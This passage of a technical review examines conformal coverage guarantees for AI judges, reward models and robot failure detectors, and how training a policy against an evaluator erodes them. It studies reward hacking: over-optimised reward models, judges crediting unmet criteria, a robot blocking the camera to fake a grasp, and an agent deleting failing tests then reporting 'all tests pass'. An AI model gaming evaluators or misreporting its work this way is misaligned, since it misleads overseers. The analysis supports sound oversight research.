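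Park and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward model to output the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. This reduced the calibration error on AIME to less than 0.10 for all six models. Part of that improvement is easy to achieve because the weakest model succeeds on only 0.4% of its attempts at AIME problems, so a reward model that always outputs a number near zero would be almost perfectly calibrated for it.

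The 10th percentile serves as a lower bound on the success probability and decides how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get at least one correct solution with probability C, one needs

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For C = 0.99, this means 2 attempts if p = 0.9, 7 if p = 0.5 and 44 if p = 0.1. An overconfident reward model can therefore lead the developer to sample far too few solutions. If it outputs 0.9 when the true probability is 0.1, the developer samples two solutions and has only a 19% chance that at least one is correct.

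Park and colleagues tested this rule with C = 0.99 and a maximum of 64 solutions per problem. With the raw scores, the rule allotted about one solution per problem, and accuracy was no better than with a single attempt. One attempt is enough only if p is at least 0.99, so the reward model must have scored nearly every problem that high before the language model had written anything. With the calibrated lower bound, the rule used between 23% and 64% of the maximum on MATH500, depending on the language model, and accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the accuracy with all 64 solutions. On AIME, it used 91% or more of the maximum.

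They also prove that if the lower bound holds for 90% of cases, the chance of success is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. The proof assumes unlimited samples and a reward model that always picks out a correct solution when there is one. Neither assumption holds in the experiments, where accuracy on MATH500 was between 46% and 86%. The proof also relies on a conformal correction to the 10th percentile, while the experiments use the fine-tuned percentile directly. The bound may therefore fail in more than 10% of cases, and the main results, which report accuracy and cost, don't show whether it does. For AIME there would be no guarantee even with the correction, because the calibration problems came from a different source.

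Using only eight continuations per step also introduces error. If the true success probability is exactly 0.5, the number of correct continuations varies by chance, and its 10th percentile is 2 out of 8. Even a perfect regression on these labels would then output a lower bound of 0.25, which would lead to 17 attempts instead of 7. This error is on the safe side but wastes compute, and more continuations per step would reduce it.

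### Failure detectors for robots

*SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small neural network takes the policy's internal activations during the rollout and outputs a failure score. The reference outcome is whether the robot completed the task.

One version of the detector adds up its outputs over time, so the score rises during successful rollouts too. A fixed threshold low enough to catch early failures would then raise an alarm late in many successful rollouts. Gu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that changes over time,

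δₜ = μₜ + hₜ,

where μₜ is the average score of successful rollouts at step t and hₜ is an allowance above it. Setting the allowance takes three steps.

1. For each successful calibration rollout, compare the score with μₜ at every step and divide the excess by a measure of the usual spread at that step.
2. Keep only the largest of these numbers, so that each rollout counts as one case.
3. Take the k-th smallest of the largest excesses, as in ordinary conformal prediction, and multiply it by the usual spread at each step to get hₜ.

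If a new successful rollout is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, its score stays below the threshold at every step with probability at least 1 − α. The construction follows FAIL-Detect (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). According to Gu and colleagues, FAIL-Detect compared failure detectors on single-task policies.

The guarantee limits only false alarms during successful rollouts. Calibration uses no failed rollouts, so the threshold doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. At α = 0.1, a detector whose scores were pure noise would raise an alarm in about 10% of both successful and failed rollouts and still meet the guarantee.

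The probability that an alarm is correct can also be well below 1 − α. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 rollouts and the detector catches seven of the ten failures. At α = 0.1 it also raises about nine false alarms on the successful rollouts, so only seven of its roughly 16 alarms are correct. A limit on missed failures would require a second threshold, calibrated on failed rollouts.

Gu and colleagues tested the detector both on tasks it had trained on and on tasks absent from training and calibration. In the LIBERO simulator, for example, they used seven tasks for training and calibration and kept three for the second test. They calibrated on the successes among 140 held-out rollouts of the seven tasks, which is roughly 75 to 120 rollouts depending on the policy. (They also chose the detector's settings on these 140 rollouts, so the guarantee isn't exact even for familiar tasks.)

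The table shows how well one version of the detector separates failures from successes, measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a random failed rollout gets a higher score than a random successful one, so 50% is chance. Pi-0 here is a robot policy, unrelated to the symbol π0.

| Policy and setting | Familiar tasks | New tasks | False alarms on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
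| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulator | 73% | 73% | close to α |
| Pi-0, LIBERO simulator | 74% | 73% | above α |
| Pi-0-FAST, LIBERO simulator | 90% | 80% | above α |
| Pi-0 reproduction, SimplerEnv simulator | 90% | 85% | close to α |
| Pi-0-FAST, real robot | 87% | 64% | above α |

On new tasks, false alarms exceeded the promised rate in three of the five settings. No competing detector stayed within the promised rate in all five, although these comparisons come from a single random split. Gu and colleagues adapted the two best methods from FAIL-Detect to many tasks, but the resulting detectors did no better than chance on the real robot's new tasks.

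For Pi-0 in LIBERO, the detector separated failures from successes as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, yet its false alarm rate still exceeded α. This can happen because separation depends only on the order of the scores. If every rollout of a new task scores somewhat higher, the order stays the same but more successful rollouts cross the threshold. Good separation is therefore no evidence that the margin still holds.

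The number of tasks also limits the coverage that can be guaranteed on a new task. All rollouts from one task count as a single case, just as repeated answers to the same question do, so seven tasks support a guarantee of at most 7/8 (87.5%) coverage, however many rollouts each task has.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under larger changes, including clutter, new objects, different lighting and new tasks. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that the detector catches. On a real robot running Pi-0, SAFE scored 0.41, while a detector that always predicts failure would score 0.73. With Pi-0-FAST, the figures were 0.75 and 0.77. The comparison is somewhat harsh on SAFE because the robot running Pi-0 failed in about 58% of rollouts, which raises the score of a detector that always predicts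 failure. The scores are also averages over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, most of which nobody would use.

To fix this, Rajaprakash and colleagues added rollouts with distracting objects and reworded instructions to both training and calibration, which raised the F1 scores to 0.54 and 0.81. They don't assume that the added rollouts are exchangeable with the original ones, and the test conditions differ from both, so the improvement comes without a coverage guarantee.

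### What if the reference outcome is wrong?

The coverage figures for AI judges all measure how often the intervals contain human ratings, and human raters make mistakes too. An interval calibrated on one panel's ratings may or may not cover the actual quality of the text, depending on the kind of mistakes the panel makes.

Random mistakes in the panel's ratings make the interval wider than necessary. Suppose the judge's error about the true quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the panel's average rating has an independent error of 0.3. The difference between judge and panel then has a standard deviation of 0.5, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the 90% margin is 0.82. This interval covers the true quality 96% of the time, because part of the margin allows for the panel's inconsistency. If the panel made no mistakes, a margin of 0.66 would be enough for 90% coverage. With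 one rater instead of three, the same judge would need a margin of about 1.08.

Mistakes that all raters share are more dangerous. Sheng and colleagues give the example of teachers who systematically underrate essays in certain linguistic styles. If the teachers mark these essays half a point too low and the interval follows their marks, the margin of 0.82 covers the essays' true quality only 79% of the time. The measured coverage would still be 90%, because the test ratings contain the same bias as the calibration ratings. Collecting more ratings from the same teachers or checking that they agree won't reveal the bias, but a second panel that doesn't share it might.

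Wrong labels affect failure detectors differently. Suppose five of 100 rollouts labelled as successes are really failures, and these five have the highest scores. A threshold set to flag ten of the 100 then flags the five failures and only five of the 95 real successes. The false alarm rate is about 5% instead of the intended 10%, but the detector also misses more failures because the threshold is higher than it would be with correct labels.

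In some applications a program can compute the reference outcome. Wan and colleagues describe formal rules for robots, such as one requiring the gripper to close within 0.25 metres of the table. The program measures how far inside or outside this limit the gripper closed, and conformal prediction can put a margin around a forecast of that number. This removes the inconsistency of human raters, but the number can still mislead if the position estimates are wrong or the rule is incomplete, as when a gripper closes at the right height but misses the cup.

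## Why does exchangeability fail when a policy is trained against the evaluator?

Selecting answers by their scores favours those the evaluator overrated. Training a policy against the evaluator is a strong form of this selection, but the effect appears even when a developer just keeps the best-scoring answers from an untrained policy.

### Picking answers by score

A toy model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the physicians' grades Y follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's error E is independent of the grade and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. The score is V = Y + E. A bell curve has 90% of its mass below 1.28 standard deviations, so with a large calibration set the 90% margin is 1.28σ = 0.64.

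Scores in this model have a variance of 1.25, of which 1 comes from differences in quality and 0.25 from the judge's error. Because error accounts for a fifth of the variance, a fifth of any score is error on average. An answer that scores 0 is as likely to be underrated as overrated, while one that scores 2 is overrated by 0.4 on average.

Developers often have a policy write several answers to a question and use only the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n sampling. The table gives the result in the toy model if the developer keeps the margin of 0.64.

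| Answers per question | Average error of the chosen answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 81% |
| 16 | 0.39 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.56 | 57% |

Best-of-16 still selects good answers, with an average true grade of 1.6 instead of 0, even though the margin no longer holds. Keeping the top tenth of a large batch lowers coverage about as much, to 71%. Wan and colleagues give the same warning about filtering robot rollouts by a verifier's scores, because the remaining rollouts no longer come from the pool used to set the margin.

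*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a much worse case from drug discovery, in which a conformal method had a nominal miss rate of 1%. Among the compounds that looked promising, meaning that the prediction set contained only the label "active", more than 30% of the sets missed the actual outcome. These two figures are compatible. If a method misses on 100 of 10,000 compounds and all 100 misses are among 300 promising ones, its miss rate is 1% overall and 33% among the promising ones.

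Selection doesn't always lower coverage. If a judge made its worst errors on mediocre answers and graded the best ones accurately, the top scorers would have smaller errors than the rest. Jin and Ren observed both too little and too much coverage among selected cases in their experiments. The toy judge loses coverage because its errors are as large at the top of the scale as anywhere else.

### Calibrating on answers picked the same way

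If the selection rule is fixed, the developer can restore the guarantee by applying the same rule to the calibration rollouts. For best-of-16, the policy writes sixteen answers to each calibration question, the judge picks one, and the physicians grade only that one. The chosen answer to a new question is then exchangeable with the chosen answers in the calibration set. In the toy model, the margin rises from 0.64 to 0.99 and coverage returns to 90%. The physicians grade the same number of answers as before, but the policy has to write sixteen times as many.

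Other selection rules are harder to apply to the calibration answers. Suppose a developer scores 100 new answers and keeps the top ten. Whether an answer makes the cut depends on the other 99, so it isn't obvious which calibration answers "would have been selected". Jin and Ren resolve this by putting a calibration answer in the place of a selected new answer and rerunning the selection. If the calibration answer is selected, it joins the *reference set*, and the margin comes from the errors in that set alone. For a top-ten rule, the reference set consists of every calibration answer that scores higher than the best rejected new answer.

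Their theorem guarantees 90% coverage among the selected answers if the selection rule does not depend on the order of the calibration data and the calibration cases are exchangeable with the new case, given the other new inputs. The rule can otherwise be as complicated as needed. It may even depend on the preliminary intervals, so a developer can also use the method when accepting only ratings with narrow intervals.

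This method leaves a smaller calibration set. Of 99 graded answers, only about ten would score above the top-ten-percent cutoff, and often fewer than the nine that a finite margin requires. Starting with 999 graded answers would leave about 100. The method therefore depends on the old policy having produced enough rollouts that would pass the selection. That is realistic for best-of-16, but training can take the policy to scores that the old policy almost never reached.

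### What training does to the errors

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average score minus β · KL(π ‖ π0). If we write λ = 1/β, the best possible policy is

πt(z) = π0(z) · exp(λV(z)) / C,

where C is the average of exp(λV) under π0 and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, divide the objective by β. It becomes the average, over rollouts from π, of

λV(z) − ln(π(z)/π0(z)) = ln C − ln(π(z)/πt(z)),

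which is ln C − KL(π ‖ πt). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and πt are identical, so πt is the unique optimum.

Each extra point of score therefore multiplies a rollout's probability relative to other rollouts by exp(λ). In the earlier example, the scores of answers A and B differ by 0.2, so setting β = 1 raises the odds of A over B from 1 to exp(0.2) = 1.22, which gives A its 55% share.

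In the bell-curve model, V = Y + E, so the factor exp(λV) splits into exp(λY) · exp(λE). Training rewards a point of error exactly as much as a point of quality. Multiplying a bell curve with variance s² by exp(λx) gives a bell curve of the same width whose centre has moved up by λs². After training, the true grades therefore average λ and the errors average λσ². The margin is still 1.28σ, so its coverage is

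P(E ≤ 1.28σ) = Φ(1.28 − λσ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For σ = 0.5, this gives:

| λ | Average score | Average true grade | Average error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 24% |

At λ = 4, the average answer is better than almost anything the old policy wrote, but the bound fails for three answers in four. A margin can therefore fail long before the policy gets worse. If a developer has physicians grade a sample of answers and the grades have risen, the developer can't tell from this whether the margin still holds.

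The true grade keeps rising with λ only because, in this model, errors are independent of quality and very large errors are extremely rare. In real training runs, true quality can eventually fall while the score keeps rising.

A more accurate judge delays the loss of coverage but doesn't prevent it. Coverage depends only on the product λσ, so with half the judge error, coverage falls to 61% at λ = 4 instead of λ = 2. The KL coefficient of 0.01 in the medical runs corresponds to λ = 100 before any rescaling of the scores, and the optimum would probably lie far beyond the last row of the table. A training run of limited length stops well short of that optimum, so a developer can't tell from the coefficient alone how much coverage has been lost.

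### Can a bound limit the loss of coverage?

Unlike the toy model, real evaluators don't have a known error distribution. One can still bound the loss of coverage without knowing it if the new rollouts are close enough to the old ones. The usual measure of closeness is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a case is drawn from either distribution with equal probability, the best possible guess about which one it came from is right with probability (1 + distance)/2.

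Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove that

coverage after the change ≥ 1 − α − distance.

For any margin q that the calibration set produces, the probability that the error is at most q is lower under the new distribution by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. Averaged over calibration sets, this probability was at least 1 − α under the old distribution, so under the new one it is at least 1 − α minus that distance. The argument requires the calibration set to be independent of the new rollout.

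Coverage depends only on the error, so one can apply the argument to the distribution of errors alone. In the toy model at λ = 2, the old and new error distributions are 0.38 apart, so the bound guarantees 52% coverage, while the true coverage is 61%. The distance between the distributions of whole rollouts is larger, because the old and new rollouts differ in quality as well as in error.

| λ | True coverage | Guaranteed, from the distance between errors | Guaranteed, from the distance between rollouts |
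|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 70% | 48% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% | 16% |
| 4 | 24% | 22% | nothing |

The bound based on errors is quite tight here, but a developer can't compute it without knowing how the new policy's errors are distributed. That requires reference outcomes for the new policy's rollouts, which the developer could use to set a new margin directly. The distance between whole rollouts can be computed without new labels, since both policies assign known probabilities to their own text, but it becomes useless very quickly.

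Long outputs make this worse. Suppose training only raises the share of technical terms in a 500-word answer from 10% to 15%, and that the words are independent. An answer then contains about 75 such terms instead of 50, and counting them identifies which policy wrote the answer about 96% of the time. The distance is 0.91, so the guaranteed coverage is zero, even if technical terms don't affect the judge's scores and its errors haven't changed.

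*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between raw data and errors. Its bound is more general because it holds for any joint distribution of the calibration and test cases, including dependent ones. The paper swaps each calibration case with the test case, one at a time, and measures how far the distribution of the whole sequence of errors moves. With equal weights, coverage falls by at most the sum of these distances divided by n + 1. If the data are exchangeable, no swap changes the distribution, so no coverage is lost.

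This generality makes the bound looser when the cases are independent. A swap changes the distribution at two positions in the sequence, so it is easier to detect than a change at one. In the toy model at λ = 2, their bound guarantees only about 38% coverage. Their method also lets a developer give less weight to calibration cases that probably differ from the test case. If every calibration case gets a weight of zero, the bound on the loss of coverage is zero, but the interval contains every possible value.

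Barber and colleagues say that the result is meaningless when the distance is very large, and they recommend the method for gradual drift, where recent cases resemble the next one. Strong optimisation is nearly the opposite, because it aims to make the policy produce rollouts that the old policy rarely produced. The more successful the training, the closer the distance gets to 1. We also can't tell from their general bound whether coverage will be too low or too high. In the toy model we know the direction because training favours positive errors.

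The toy model also changes only which rollouts occur. Real training can break exchangeability in three other ways, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

### The policy produces different rollouts

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its outcome stays the same. For the medical judge, this means a physician would give the same answer the same grade whichever policy wrote it. That is plausible for text, because the physician reads the whole answer.

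In the toy model, even the relation between score and grade survives training. At every λ, answers with score V have grades that average 0.8V, with a standard deviation of 0.45. A developer who had used the bound

Y ≥ 0.8V − 0.57

would have kept 90% coverage at every λ, because this bound already allows for the fact that high scores contain more error. Covariate shift is therefore the most tractable of the four breaks.

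It is hard to check whether the relation continues at higher scores. At λ = 2 the average score is 2.5, which the old policy exceeds about once in 80 rollouts, so a calibration set of a thousand rollouts would include about a dozen. At λ = 4 the average score is 5, which the old policy exceeds about once in 250,000 rollouts. The same calibration set almost certainly contains none of these, so the developer would have to assume that a fifth of the score is still error there. Correcting the margin by density ratios is limited by the same shortage of high-scoring rollouts.

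Covariate shift can invalidate a margin even if the policy isn't trained to raise the evaluator's score. *Coverage You Can Steer* (Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues, 2026) studied the automated design of small neural networks. A policy proposes designs and learns from their measured rewards. Measuring a reward means training the proposed network, which takes a lot of compute, so a predictor that needs less compute estimates the reward first. A conformal filter adds a margin to the estimate and discards the design if this upper bound falls below a threshold.

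One such filter was calibrated on designs from early in the search. As the policy improved, its designs stopped resembling the calibration designs. Coverage drifted above the target in some cases, which wasted training on poor designs, and below it in others, which threw away good ones. In one search space, the filter discarded the best network. Recalibrating the filter periodically made coverage less variable but didn't keep it at the target.

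Part of the problem was that the policy built some networks layer by layer, and the filter had to judge them at every stage. The mix of shallow and deep networks changed within each attempt, so a single margin was too wide for some depths and too narrow for others. According to Brandimarte and colleagues, the direction of the error depended on where in the search the calibration took place. Training against the evaluator also consistently pushes the policy towards rollouts that the evaluator overrates.

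### The same evidence goes with a different outcome

An evaluator often sees only part of a rollout. Suppose a success detector gets one camera image from the end of each attempt to pick up a cup. When the gripper appears to hold the cup in an image from the old policy, it really does 95% of the time, and the detector gives each of these attempts a score of 0.95. The error, score minus outcome, is −0.05 on the successes and 0.95 on the failures. The 90% margin for these attempts is therefore −0.05, and the lower bound on the outcome is 1. The bound treats each of these attempts as a success and is correct for 95% of them.

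Now suppose training leads the policy to hold the gripper between the camera and the cup, which produces the same image as grasping the cup but is easier. If only 40% of these attempts are real successes, coverage falls to 40%. The images and scores haven't changed, so a monitor that compares old and new images would detect no difference.

In symbols, let x be what the evaluator sees and h what it doesn't see. The probability of success for a given image is

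P(Y | x) = Σ P(Y | x, h) · P(h | x),

summed over the possible values of h. The laws of physics fix the first factor, but the policy influences the second, which is how often a given image comes with a real grasp.

Whether the change counts as a covariate shift therefore depends on what the developer records. A second camera at the side would make the two kinds of attempt look different, and the relation between the images and the outcome could stay the same. Without that camera, no reweighting of the images can repair the margin. The same applies to a judge who reads a coding agent's final report but not the commands the agent ran. The statement "all tests pass" may have been true nearly every time under the old policy, but a policy trained on the judge's score may write it after deleting the tests that failed.

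Mahrous and Di Pietro use a framework from Perdomo and colleagues (2020), called *performative prediction*, that covers changes of this kind. In it, a map D assigns to each predictor f the joint distribution D(f) of inputs and outcomes once f is in use. Ordinary statistics assumes that D(f) is the same for every f. For an evaluator V, D(V) is the distribution of rollouts and outcomes under a policy trained against V.

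Mahrous and Di Pietro illustrate the idea with a bank that lends to every applicant whose credit score is above a threshold. A loan can help a borrower through a difficult period or add to a debt that is already too large, so receiving it changes the probability of default. If the bank lowers the threshold, applicants with scores between the old and new thresholds now get loans, and their outcomes change although their credit scores don't. A margin calibrated before the change may be wrong for these applicants. Mahrous and Di Pietro also study coverage at the point where repeated retraining no longer changes the distribution.

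### The policy depends on the calibration data

The rank argument behind conformal prediction also fails if the calibration data influenced which rollout the policy produces, even if the change in distribution is small and known exactly.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduces the term *feedback covariate shift* for this dependence combined with a covariate shift, and defines it in three steps.

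1. Nature supplies n independent labelled cases from one distribution.
2. These particular cases determine a new distribution of inputs.
3. The test input comes from the new distribution, and its outcome follows the same relation between input and outcome as before.

The main example is a protein engineer who measures the fitness of some proteins, fits a model to the measurements and searches for a new protein with a high predicted fitness. Suppose one measurement came out too high by chance. The model will then tend to overrate similar proteins, and the search will tend to choose one of them. The protein the engineer tests therefore depends on the earlier measurements. In ordinary covariate shift, the test inputs also come from a different distribution, but they are independent of the labelled data. Performative prediction is broader than the protein example because it also allows the relation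 between input and outcome to change.

Each measurement requires laboratory work, so the engineer uses the same ones to fit the model and to quantify its errors. An evaluator's developer can keep the rollouts independent of the calibration errors by setting aside a calibration set that isn't used to train either the evaluator or the policy. The rollouts will still undergo covariate shift.

It is hard to keep the calibration set separate because it can influence the policy through the developer's decisions. A developer might use the calibration data to estimate the risk of several saved versions of the policy, then release the most strongly optimised version that still appears safe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues point out in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) that this favours versions whose estimated risk is too low by chance. Suppose ten versions all have a true miss rate of 12%, and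 the developer measures each on its own 100 labelled rollouts. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 7% on average. A developer who wants at most 10% misses would accept that version, although its true miss rate is also 12%.

According to Prinster and colleagues, existing conformal methods could give valid intervals for any fixed policy, but using the intervals to choose the policy voids the guarantee. The guarantee fails for the same reason when a developer picks a judge's prompt by its errors on the calibration set, stops training when the calibration errors look acceptable, or adds a penalty for a fault found in the calibration answers and continues training.

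Exchangeability can also fail when the calibration questions were used in training. Training adjusted the medical policy to the judge's verdicts on those questions, so its answers to them may contain different errors from its answers to new questions. Even if physicians graded fresh answers to the training questions, the resulting margin wouldn't be guaranteed for new questions.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) excludes the extreme case in which an adversary chooses the test questions after seeing the calibration set. Exchangeability then fails by design, and the method's guarantee does not apply. The paper classifies an agent updated after calibration as "temporal drift". That label fits an update made for unrelated reasons, but it understates the problem if the update came from training against the evaluator,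 because the evaluator is then more likely to misjudge the new rollouts.

### The evaluator itself changes

Developers often retrain the evaluator along with the policy. They collect human preferences on the latest rollouts and update the reward model, so that it learns to recognise tricks the policy has discovered. Wan and colleagues describe a robotics method in which a policy, a learned simulator and a reward model improve one another over several rounds.

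Retraining changes V, so the old margin q describes a judge that is no longer in use. Better average agreement with human graders doesn't justify keeping q, because the margin depends on the upper tail of the errors, and the new judge may have larger errors there.

The developer can partly repair this break without paying for new grades. The physicians' grades of the old rollouts remain correct, so the developer can run the new judge on the same answers and recompute the errors. This gives a valid margin for the new judge on the *old* policy's rollouts, provided those answers played no part in retraining the judge. If they did, the margin will tend to be too narrow.

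A margin calibrated on one policy's rollouts is not guaranteed to hold for the rollouts of an updated policy. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), which puts conformal intervals around predictions for groups of cases that a control policy acts on, requires the developer to fix the model, the prediction rule and the policy before calibration begins. After any update, the developer must freeze the new policy and calibrate again on new cases. The paper uses 100 calibration cases, which under this rule support a margin for only one version of the policy. A developer who updates the policy a thousand times and wants a guarantee after each update would need 100,000 labels.

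## How much accuracy is lost under training, and how can a stale margin be detected?

Whether fresh labels are worth collecting after each update depends on how fast an evaluator's errors grow during training. Researchers have measured this growth since 2022, mostly as a rise in average error rather than a loss of coverage.

### Early measurements with a stand-in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human graders with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then used the smaller models as evaluators and optimised policies against them. Because the gold model could score any answer without human graders, the researchers could track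 the true reward throughout.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the evaluator's score kept rising. With d = √KL(πt ‖ π0), two formulas fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. According to the same formulas, the policy loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks were higher and came at a larger d.

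Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is 5.9. It then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is 10.0. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use their results to calculate how many more comparisons would delay the peak by a given distance.

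The previous section's bell-curve model can't reproduce the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within that data, so the reward model learns to score them higher and still does so where extra length no longer helps. A correction fitted to ordinary answers would then fail on the highest-scoring ones.

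These curves don't give a KL distance at which a margin stops being valid. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues warn that a well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL. They also note that their reward models may make correlated mistakes, in which case the gold model would miss some errors that people would notice.

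### What a panel of judges finds in current training runs

Mahmoud and colleagues tested evaluators on tasks like those developers now use them for. They trained the same policy on medical and on science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, graded the answers by the same rubrics.

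With GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 iterations apart on 300 test questions. They took the criteria that the evaluator had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

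| Evaluator and domain | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 65% is the share of new credits that were false, not the evaluator's error rate across all criteria. This share can rise partly because real improvements become rarer while false credits continue at the same rate. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% on the medical questions and rose by about 25 percentage points.

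HealthBench, an external benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, supports the panel's results. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from about 0.23 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Training with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker evaluator, still improved the policy overall, but the evaluator's own score gave no sign that training should stop at step 200.

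Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 53,447 false credits. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the evaluator gave credit for only one. Other common mistakes were inferring a claim that the answer never made and accepting an answer that was merely on the right topic. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, which suggests that the policy made existing kinds of mistakes more frequent rather than producing new kinds. If so, the old policy's rollouts already contain examples of these mistakes. The evidence is limited because a language model assigned the categories, and mistakes within a category can still grow in size.

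The panel is an imperfect reference. On about 3,200 medical verdicts by human experts, its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passed and failed criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. When GPT-OSS-120B disagrees with the panel, therefore, the panel may be wrong. Each training configuration also had only one run, so we don't know how much the results vary between runs.

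A reliable panel would still miss faults in the rubric. On the medical questions, model judges preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they did not. Without the rubric, they rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so adding material was an easy way to gain points. A margin around the rubric grade could keep its full coverage while the answers got worse in these respects.

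### Has anyone measured coverage itself?

No published study appears to have computed an evaluator's conformal coverage both before and after a policy was trained against it. Results on over-optimisation show growing error, which is a good reason to expect coverage to fall, but they don't measure how far it falls.

Coverage can't be determined from average error alone. With a margin of 0.20, a judge that now overrates every answer by 0.15 still has full coverage. One that overrates 30% of answers by 0.50 and grades the rest correctly has the same average error but only 70% coverage.

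Rank correlation is no better as a substitute. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) found that a frozen judge's correlation with an external panel fell sharply as √KL grew. The researchers then updated the judge after each of five rounds of training, using labels it had produced itself. The correlation recovered briefly each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the rounds. This is strong evidence that the judge became less useful for ranking, but correlation can also fall because a trained policy's outputs have become more alike, even if the errors stay the same size. Conversely, in the bell-curve model, the correlation between score and grade stays at 0.89 while coverage collapses.

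Several studies come close to measuring how much coverage a stale margin loses when a policy is trained against the evaluator. Brandimarte and colleagues observed a stale margin fail to maintain its coverage, but their policy learned from measured rewards, not from the predictor's scores. *C-GRPO* (2026) checked coverage at checkpoints during the training of a language model and found a worst shortfall of 0.2 percentage points, but it recalibrated at every checkpoint, so this result applies to fresh margins. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that coverage can collapse before accuracy does, but in that study developers fine-tune the predictor itself.

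*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) has nearly the right setup for measuring how much accuracy is lost under training. It calibrates a frozen judge on the initial policy's rollouts, then trains the policy on the resulting intervals, which it reweights as the policy changes. Its main result is that the trained policy solves more reasoning problems than policies trained by competing methods, which could happen whether or not the intervals keep their coverage. Measuring the loss would also require comparing the original intervals with reference outcomes for the final policy's answers.

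### Testing a margin directly

Wan and colleagues recommend reporting an evaluator's error on rollouts from the first and last checkpoints, with both sets labeled the same way. They note that robotics still lacks such measurements.

1. Keep the evaluator and the margin q fixed.
2. Choose questions that played no part in training or calibration, and have π0 and πt each answer every question once. Nobody selects answers by their scores.
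3. Mix the two sets of answers and have the same physicians grade them by the same rubric, without telling them which policy wrote which answer.
4. Count the misses, E > q, separately for each policy.

With 200 labels per policy, the standard error of a coverage estimate near 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many labels.

| Labels per checkpoint | Standard error near 90% coverage | Grading time for both checkpoints, at five minutes each |
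|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 8 hours |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 33 hours |
| 800 | 1.1 points | 133 hours |

Suppose the physicians find 20 misses among the 200 old answers and 44 among the 200 new ones. Coverage has fallen from 90% to 78%. This 12-point drop has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With samples of this size, a fall from 90% to 88% would be too small to distinguish from chance.

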